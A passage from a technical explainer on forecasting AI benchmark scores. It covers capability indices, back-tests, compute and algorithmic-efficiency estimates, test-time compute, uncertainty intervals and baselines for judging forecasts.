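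A forecaster should also leave the target benchmark out of the capability score. SWE-bench Verified is one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so predicting its scores from the published index values partly means predicting them from themselves. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by recalculating PC-1 without the target benchmark each time.

### Six routes from an input to a score

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of forecasts with and without a capability score. They forecast benchmark scores from either release date or scaled compute, which is training compute adjusted for how the developer divided it between model size and training text. For each input, they predicted the benchmark score directly, through PC-1, and through the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena.

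Elo ratings are available for nearly all leading models, and they can keep rising after models master a set of questions. On the standard Elo scale, a 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool. It also measures what people like, and models with similar ratings can have very different benchmark scores. Google's Gemma-2-2B was rated 1140 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B was rated 1125, yet they scored 25% and 45% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Elo and PC-1 agree fairly well, with a straight-line fit between them accounting for 74% of the variation.

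The back-test used 38 open models, most released between mid-2023 and late 2024, and six benchmarks covering instruction following, reasoning, maths and expert knowledge. Pimpale and colleagues ordered the models by release date and divided them into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on.

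The first test covered only the last step, using each model's actual PC-1, Elo rating, compute or date to predict its benchmark scores. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 6.8 percentage points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for date.

They then tested the full routes on frontier models only. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model, or model with less compute, scored higher. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

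| Middle step | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using PC-1 as the middle step reduced the error by about a third when predicting from date and by about an eighth when predicting from compute. The gain may come from extra data, since the step from PC-1 to benchmark score was also fitted to models that weren't on the frontier. When every step is a straight line fitted to the same models, the chain can just repeat the direct trend.

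Using Elo as the middle step made forecasts from date more accurate and forecasts from compute much less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues don't explain the 19.7-point error in the compute forecasts, and it may come from only a few large misses.

### Why date did better than compute

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test but the best starting point in the second, because the tests covered different models. Developers release small models all the time, so it is hard to infer much about a typical model from its date alone. Among frontier models, a later date usually means both more compute and better methods, and scaled compute reflects only the increase in compute.

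Even so, date predicted scores better than compute only when a capability score was the middle step. Without that step, compute was slightly better. The two columns also cover slightly different sets of models, because the input determines which models are on the frontier. On MMLU-Pro, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini is on the compute frontier, since no model with less compute scored higher, but it isn't on the date frontier. A compute frontier therefore includes unusually efficient small models, whose scores may be hard to predict from the compute of earlier models.

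There were also very few frontier models. Going by the scores Pimpale and colleagues list, only nine of the 38 models were on the date frontier for MMLU-Pro, and the back-test used five of those only for fitting, which left four to test the forecasts on. The test periods were short, some only two months, so the back-test shows little about how errors grow over a year or more.

The data had other problems. Pimpale and colleagues dropped 13 models because they didn't know how much text the developers had used, although the routes that start from date don't need that number. Qwen2.5-72B is also listed as scoring 1% on hard maths problems, while the older Qwen2-72B is listed at 38%, probably because of a problem with marking the answers. The ranking of the six routes is therefore weak evidence, though PC-1 does better than no middle step for both inputs.

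### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the scores of AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

They used release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict benchmark scores. PC-1 had done slightly better than Elo, but some leading models lacked results on the benchmarks needed to calculate it. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with the same simple scaffold, a program that let each model use a command line, run Python and edit files, and stopped it after 50 messages. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results for eight models.

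A least-squares refit of the scores they list reproduces their SWE-bench forecast. Seven models set a new record for Elo at release, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and the line through them is

Elo = 1,261 + 77 × (year − 2024.19)

which gives 1,400 for January 2026. The sigmoid through the 14 models with both an Elo rating and a SWE-bench score is

score = σ(−1.67 + 0.013 × (Elo − 1,260))

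An Elo of 1,400 gives the published forecast of 54%. Multiplying the two slopes gives the forecast's rate of increase, which is almost exactly one logit a year.

They also made forecasts for agents with better elicitation, such as better prompts and tools. For these, they added the best results from public leaderboards. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the best published scores at the end of 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It also gives the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people that the same article reviews.

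| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, better elicitation | Median survey forecast | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Only the forecasts with better elicitation can be compared directly with the published records. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The median forecast in a survey of a large group of interested people was off in the same direction on each benchmark, by slightly more.

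The 54% and 55% forecasts are for agents in one scaffold, so checking them would mean running the best models of January 2026 in that scaffold. A record of 80.9% from a developer's own set-up doesn't show that the 54% forecast was wrong.

The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was probably too low, though the conditions differ here too. Gemini 3 Pro holds the record of 1.13, which covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues list a score of 0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI gives the model's best score as 0.61. If the difference in conditions still added about 0.1 a year later, it explains only a quarter of the gap between 0.73 and 1.13.

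The sources disagree on the highest possible RE-Bench score, which sets the top of the sigmoid. Pimpale and colleagues used 1.67, Epoch AI calculates 1.82, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* puts it at around 2.0. All three are well above the scores so far, so the choice mostly affects longer-range forecasts.

### How much elicitation matters

The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. That gap is 1.2 logits, or more than a year of progress at the forecast rate. The best scaffolds used prompts written for the benchmark, separate steps for finding the bug and writing tests, and repeated attempts.

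A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey's organisers didn't count a reported score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because it was the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing a real bug usually can't check five answers against hidden tests and keep the one that passes.

A trend fitted to leaderboard records therefore mixes better models with better scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, this seems to have made the forecast too high. The record was about 62% in December 2024. Adding one logit, the yearly gain from the simple-scaffold fit, gives 82% for the end of 2025, close to the actual 80.9%. The 87% forecast required a gain of 1.4 logits, as if elicitation would keep raising scores on top of the gains from better models. This is only one benchmark, checked in hindsight, but it suggests that forecasters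 should estimate the model and scaffold trends separately.

### Faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified

Errors in the benchmark make the result harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, less than the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast assuming a ceiling of 100%.

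The highest achievable score is uncertain. Epoch AI cites estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and doubts that errors kept the record down to about 80%. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, so the forecast implied that one model would solve as many problems as all of those models together. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores. Because faulty problems lower scores and exposure in training raises them, a miss of 6 points is weak evidence of whether the forecast of ability was right.

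On Cybench, the record was higher than the forecast by the equivalent of six or seven tasks, which faulty tests can't explain. Pimpale and colleagues noted that few people had yet tried to get the best out of models on Cybench. Their two forecasts for it were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, so there was plenty of room to improve elicitation. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from models built before reasoning training became common.

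## Accounting for progress that size and data do not measure

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. A forecast based only on training compute would have given both models about the same score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes this comparison and infers that, among OpenAI's models without reasoning training, the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by 2x to 5x a year.

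Part of the difference comes from better model designs and training methods, and much of the rest may come from better data. A token of junk adds as much to dataset size as a token of a good textbook, but developers now filter their text heavily and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

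Model size and dataset size also leave out post-training and test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers.

### Effective compute

Forecasters usually combine these gains into one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is 1 on some chosen date and grows as methods improve. If it reaches 3 a year later, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run gives the same performance as a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would have with the old methods.

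Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, or 225x in two years. If efficiency grows 6x a year instead, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 900x in two years, which is 4 times as much. If the link function adds one logit for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the two forecasts differ by log10(4), or 0.6 logits.

| Score now | In two years, no efficiency gain | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 6x a year |
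|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 54% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 72% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% | 95% |

The choice between 3x and 6x changes the forecast by 14 points for a benchmark now at 10%, but by only 4 points for one at 50%. Leaving out efficiency changes the forecast more than that choice does in every row.

The forecaster has to fit the slope of the link function to models that share the same methods. A slope fitted to successive record-setting models already includes the effect of better methods, so applying it to effective compute would count that effect twice.

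### Splitting past progress between compute and methods

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how fast the efficiency factor had grown since 2012. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. Only 231 models had all the information they needed, and they dropped about 50 of those so that no paper supplied more than three models.

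They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let each parameter and each token become more valuable every year:

L = A/(N × e^(n·t))^α + B/(D × e^(d·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly growth rates in the value of a parameter and a token. The formula omits the constant E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, the efficiency factor grows e^(n+d)-fold each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

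Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and checked how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 3.9x a year (2.1x to 12x). Pooling all the versions gives 7.5 months, or 3.0x a year, but widens the interval to between 1.4x and about 130x.

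If the pooled rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a log scale, physical compute accounts for nearly 60% of that growth. However, no model in the data shows an efficiency gain as large as 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold estimate extrapolates a rate measured over smaller gains.

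Ho and colleagues also split the improvement in loss between pairs of models using Shapley values. This method switches the inputs from their old to their new values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement from each switch. It attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods. The share for methods fell over time. Better use of data accounts for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 model to a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share fell mainly because spending on compute rose so fast.

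A constant yearly rate also hides sudden improvements. Adding a separate term for transformers suggests that their introduction alone improved performance as much as 9.6 times more compute would have (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x), or nearly two years of average progress. A forecast that assumes a steady rate will be too low just after such an advance and may be too high during a period without one.

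### Why later estimates are higher

Because Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, their rate leaves out improvements in post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes some of these, since it uses capability scores instead of loss. Its formula is

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, whose members share their methods and data. The average is 0.168. With k fixed, each model's capability and compute give its b, which rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. Depending on which Llama family supplies k, the estimate could be anywhere from 1x to 50x.

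*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a higher estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, such as 20 or 25 points, it lists the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line fitted to their compute over time gives the rate of progress at that level. The median rate is 16x a year, and a weighted average is 57x.

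Estimates of progress at single ability levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest came from the 45-point level, which Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less estimated compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its level of ability, not because training methods improved that much in a week. The slope is still very steep without Grok 3, however, so that model doesn't explain all of it.

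| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preferred version | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3.9x | 2.1x to 12x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability of leading models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI, median | Cost of matching earlier models | 16x | 2x to 30,000x across levels |
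| MIRI, overall judgement | Same, for the following year | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others show how much the answer varies between families or levels.

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of the stronger model they want to match, which isn't possible for a developer setting a new record. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for forecasting when a cheap or open model will reach a given score, but it is probably too high for forecasting the record.

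The estimate also depends on the method. In an appendix, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* drew lines through the most efficient models, much as MIRI did, and got a median of about 10x a year instead of 6x. Its main estimate also excludes models known to be distilled, while MIRI's includes them.

MIRI takes each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting but doesn't count the extra computation used to answer. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter argued that this omission makes the estimate too high, since some of the computation has moved from training to answering. The commenter also noted that developers are more likely to have trained newer models specifically for benchmarks.

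Even the lower estimates may be too high. Some assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate.

For a forecast of the top score, a central range of 3x to 10x a year seems reasonable. With compute growing 5x a year, a top score of 20% today would then rise to between 72% and 88% in two years. The range would be wider still if it included uncertainty about compute and the link function.

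### Why date and compute are hard to separate

Compute and methods have improved together, so many different ways of dividing the progress between them fit the same history. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their estimate. A calculation with figures from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows the problem. Capability among leading models rose 0.55 units a year. If their compute grew 5x a year, it contributed k × ln(5) units a year, where k is the capability gained per unit of log compute. Methods contributed the rest, so the split depends on the value of k.

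| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain from compute | Gain left for methods | Implied efficiency gain | Gain per year if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 4.2x | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3.1x | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20x | 0.45 |

The paper's own estimates for the three families, which use each model's actual compute, are 5x, 4x and 20x. The last column applies if compute growth halves on a log scale, from 5x to 2.2x a year, and methods keep improving at the same rate.

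If past trends continue, all three rows give the same forecast, a gain of 0.55 units a year, so an error in k matters only if compute and methods stop growing together. With a smaller k, methods account for more of the past gain, and matching any given improvement in methods takes more compute. Together, these effects raise the implied efficiency gain from about 4x to 20x when k falls by a third.

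Comparisons within a model family can separate the two, but here they cover only three families of four models each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports some suspicion about the Llama 3.1 result but no good reason to exclude it.

### What a given amount of compute can achieve

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares models with similar compute from different dates, to find out whether the score attainable after post-training changes over time for a given amount of pre-training compute. The data cover about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly of open models, and about 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted

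attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀(C))

where y₀ is the bottom of the curve, L is its height, and C is the compute used to pre-train the base model. They fitted the curve to the 98th percentile of scores, so that about 2% of models should score above it. To do this, they penalised a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

The researchers didn't use the highest score because one odd model can set it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. The next-best versions of the same model scored 36% and 8%. A real improvement in methods would usually show up in several models, so they suspected that a result like this might come from leaked test questions or training for the benchmark.

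To test whether the curves hold for later models, researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models from each of the first three periods and compared it with the models from the next period.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve carry over to later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
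| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly, with a small early rise |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No, it moved up |

On the four benchmarks marked "Yes", the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A curve that is far too high would also pass this test, because the share can't exceed 100%. The penalty score is a better check because it also depends on how far models fall below the curve, and it stayed stable on these four benchmarks.

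Each period after the first lasted only three months. If methods improve 3x a year and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one logit, three months of progress adds at most 3 points to a score, which a test this short could easily miss. Zhang and colleagues evaluated newer models, released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed, and the old curves still lay above nearly all of them except on MATH Level 5. This longer test is better evidence that, outside mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute rose slowly.

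The main tests also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods. They show that a curve can stay accurate over time for models of familiar size, but not whether it is accurate for models with more compute than any in the data. Forecasts of the next record usually concern such models. Most of the models tested were also fairly small. In the first period, for example, 167 were versions of Llama 3 8B.

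The results for mathematics suggest that no single efficiency factor works for every benchmark. In a separate fit by model size, the estimated attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Part of each increase comes from compute, because developers now train models of this size on far more text. But post-training raises scores much more on mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, where pre-trained models already score close to the curve.

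Frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder part of GPQA, also rise with training compute, while their scores on MATH Level 5 and a practice version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, show no such pattern. Someone forecasting a mathematics benchmark should therefore estimate the efficiency gain from mathematics scores, even if there are fewer of them, rather than use an estimate from a general index.

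### Reasoning models and test-time compute

The large gains in mathematics came with reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates cut the training compute needed for a given score about tenfold. Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate implies that the compute needed falls threefold a year, so a tenfold reduction would take about two years. Reasoning models achieved it within months, which made forecasts based on pre-training inputs too low.

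Reasoning may not explain all of the speed-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* searched for a change in the trend among leading models and found one in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 units a year after it. However, the same search found a change 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so its result is weak evidence of what caused the speed-up or exactly when it began.

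Reasoning models also make training compute a worse measure of the total cost of reaching a score. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much compute to train. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given score would fall about 40x a year. But the newer model costs more to run, because it writes many more tokens at a similar price per token. Some of the apparent efficiency gain is therefore a shift in spending from training the model to running it.

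The obvious remedy is to add test-time compute as an input:

score = σ(a × log₁₀(C) + b × log₁₀(T) + c)

Here C is effective training compute and T is the computation used per question, roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens processed. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, a model that scores 50% would reach 73% with ten times the training compute, or 62% with ten times the computation per question.

To estimate b, the forecaster needs scores for the same model at several test-time budgets. Comparing different models doesn't work well because newer ones usually have both better training and larger budgets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning and 41 without it, a gain of 0.36 logits. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds one logit, the same gain would take 2.3 times as much training compute. Two settings aren't enough to tell whether a third, with a larger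 budget, would add as much again.

The effect also depends on how the developer trained the model. A model without reasoning training may gain little from a longer answer, so a single value of b would be wrong for both old and new models. The formula needs a separate b for reasoning models, or a term that lets b change with the amount of reasoning training. Such a term is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training.

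Published scores would need to come with the number of tokens, the number of attempts, and any tools the model used. The forecaster would also have to predict T, which depends on what testers are willing to pay. If T is too uncertain, it is better to forecast the score at a fixed budget, such as $1 per question, than a record with no spending limit.

### Forecasts for slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of AI time horizons under slower compute growth depends on how compute affects methods. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the efficiency factor grows through experiments, which themselves need compute. Writing A for the efficiency factor and E for the compute used in experiments, they assume

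dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ sets how much extra experiments help and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a developer always spends the same shares of its compute on training and experiments, slower growth in total compute slows both parts of effective compute equally.

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if the horizon is a power of effective compute, so

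growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

where both rates are on a log scale.

In a test of the power law on 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation in log time horizon that remained after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. Replacing actual compute with scaled compute raised this to 95%. But most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

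Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI spending projections in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving as before. The four-year delay for month-long tasks rises to seven years if agents have to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time.

A slowdown delays harder targets more because more of the growth comes after it. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, and halving the growth of compute stretches this to 14 months. Each remaining doubling then takes seven months longer, so a target two doublings away is delayed by 14 months and one ten doublings away by almost six years. An 80% time horizon is shorter than a 50% one for the same agent, so it needs more doublings to reach a month.

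They also tried other assumptions. If progress in methods depends on the number of researchers as well as on compute, and hiring continues at its past rate, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The two families also give weak evidence that the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow. If it does, the delays become much longer, and tasks that take a week would arrive seven years late instead of two.

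The most important assumption is that progress in methods slows when growth in compute slows. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this with a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Some advances also help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this is common, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger training runs and would shrink if those runs stopped growing. But better data may not need larger runs, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

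Forecasting a benchmark score involves the same choice. The table uses the earlier example of a benchmark where the score is now 20%, with a link function that adds one logit per tenfold increase in effective compute. In the table, "halves" means that growth halves on a log scale, so 5x a year becomes 2.2x.

| Assumption for the next two years | Efficiency had been growing 3x a year | Efficiency had been growing 6x a year |
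|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 5x a year | 72% | 83% |
| Growth in compute halves, methods improve as before | 57% | 70% |
| Growth in compute halves, and so does growth in efficiency | 45% | 52% |

When progress in methods slows too, the forecast falls by a further 12 to 18 points. The second row suits a forecaster who thinks recent gains came mostly from better data and post-training, and the third suits one who thinks they came mostly from large experiments. Existing data can't show which view is right, because growth in compute has not yet slowed for long enough to reveal the effect on methods.

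## Combining the parts and checking the forecast against results

The compute projection and the fitted link function each have some error, and a forecast has to combine these errors into a single range. The range is often more useful than the central estimate because it shows how surprising a given result would be.

### A forecast with its uncertainty

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% today and a forecaster wants to predict the best score a year from now. The forecaster expects training compute to grow by 0.70 on a base-10 log scale (a factor of 5), with a standard deviation of 0.15. The link function adds 0.7 logits per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This slope is estimated from successive record-setting models, so it already includes the effect of better methods. A residual error with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits covers everything the formula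 leaves out, such as one developer's unusually good post-training.

A score of 40% is −0.405 logits. Growth in compute adds 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49, which gives 0.085 logits, or 52%.

| Source of error | Calculation | Error, logits | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 0.7 × 0.15 | 0.105 | 9% |
| Slope | 0.70 × 0.2 | 0.14 | 16% |
| Compute and slope both wrong | 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.03 | 1% |
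| Residual | | 0.30 | 74% |
| *Total* | root of the summed squares | 0.35 | 100% |

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.57 logits, in each direction, so it runs from 38% to 66%. That is wide for a one-year forecast, but the total error of 0.35 logits is about 9 points near the middle of the scale, close to the typical error of 8 points for the best route in Pimpale and colleagues' back-test.

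The residual contributes most of the uncertainty. Knowing next year's compute exactly would only narrow the interval from 28 points to 27, while halving the residual would narrow it to 19. So for a one-year forecast, studying why models with similar compute get different scores is more useful than refining the compute projection.

Each source's share of the variance changes over longer periods. If the error in the yearly growth rate is the same every year, the three-year forecast is 74%, with an interval of 51% to 89%. The slope accounts for 47% of the variance, compute for 27% and the residual for 24%. These figures assume that the residual stays at 0.3 logits, which is optimistic.

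### Simulating the forecast

Simulation gives the same answer and can handle complications that the formula leaves out. The forecaster draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the score, and repeats this about 10,000 times. One draw might have growth of 0.85, a slope of 0.6 and a residual of −0.2, which gives −0.405 + 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.095 logits, or a score of 48%. The forecaster then sorts the scores and takes the middle one as the central forecast and the 500th and 9,500th as the ends of the 90% interval.

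About 8% of the draws in this example fall below today's 40%. A particular new model could score that low, but a record can't fall, so a forecaster predicting the record replaces those draws with 40%, and the interval becomes 40% to 66%. The forecaster can include uncertainty about the ceiling just as easily, by drawing a new ceiling each time.

The errors may also be correlated. If outsiders underestimate how fast compute has been growing, they will project too little growth, but they will also fit too steep a slope, because they attribute the same rise in scores to a smaller rise in compute. These errors partly cancel. A wave of investment, on the other hand, could bring both more compute and more work on post-training, pushing both compute and the residual above the forecast.

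To simulate a correlation of ρ between the error in compute and another error, the forecaster draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂. The error in compute is z₁ times its standard deviation, and the other error is (ρ·z₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·z₂) times its standard deviation. A correlation of 0.5 between compute and the residual widens the interval to between 36% and 67%. A correlation of −0.5 between compute and the slope gives an interval of 38% to 65%. Neither correlation makes much difference here, but the one between compute and the slope matters more over three years, when those two quantities dominate the uncertainty.

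Choosing ρ is mostly guesswork. An alternative is to bootstrap the whole chain, taking the growth rate and slope from the same sample each time. This preserves any correlation that comes from the data, but not one that comes from future investment.

A simulation also assumes that the forecast's structure is correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, but that disagreement between independent trends signals uncertainty. If one route gives 52% and another, through a capability score, gives 60%, the forecaster can take half the draws from each, which widens the range.

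### A fair back-test

The residual error should come from a back-test. The scatter of past scores around the fitted curve is usually too small, because the forecaster fitted the curve to those same scores.

A fair back-test uses only the data available on the cut-off date, so it excludes both later models and later revisions to old compute estimates and scores. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasting survey first gave the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3%, and later changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error.

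Starting scores can also change around the time of a survey. OpenAI's o3 results raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% around then. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so a forecast of no change was off by 39 points if it started from 2% and by 17 if it started from 24%. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after opening it, but some people still seem to have used the old score for SWE-bench Verified.

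The forecaster should also choose the curve, the ceiling and the rule for selecting models before looking at the errors. In the SuperGLUE example, the choice of ceiling alone changed the forecast by more than four points. Trying ten versions and reporting only the most accurate one makes the method look better than it is. Forecasters can't easily forget how a famous benchmark turned out, so it is safer to make these choices using some benchmarks and test them on others.

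Checking a forecast at one cut-off date is not enough. The record on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9% until Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022. That was the first of four yearly dates for which a forecasting contest had collected predictions. The contest's forecast of 12.7% was therefore nearly 38 points too low, but it would have been about 6 points too high a day earlier.

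Forecasts made from neighbouring cut-off dates share most of their data, so ten cut-offs on a benchmark with a two-year history provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. Adding more benchmarks helps, but a strong new model can raise scores on all of them at once, so their results aren't fully independent either. The time between cut-off and result should also match the horizon of the real forecast, because accuracy at two months is weak evidence of accuracy at two years.

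Finally, the back-test should check the ranges as well as the central forecasts. About nine in ten results should fall inside the 90% intervals, but verifying this takes many forecasts. If the intervals capture only 70% of results, there is a 15% chance that at least nine of ten independent results will fall inside them.

### What the forecast has to beat

A forecast built from inputs is worth making only if it is more accurate than simpler methods on the same dates. The two obvious methods to compare it with are assuming scores won't change and extrapolating past scores directly.

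*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that, for scores a year ahead, forecasting no change gave an average error about a third lower than forecasting the average of all past scores. For scores a month ahead, the error was about a fifth lower. In the monthly test, every method that modelled the scores over time, including a straight line, beat the no-change forecast. The average of past scores is therefore too easy a baseline for judging a forecasting method.

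People often fail to beat these baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Individual participants were no more accurate than a forecast of no change or a continued trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend. However, many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities such as climate technology, for which no change is a strong forecast. That forecast is much easier to beat on a fast-moving AI benchmark.

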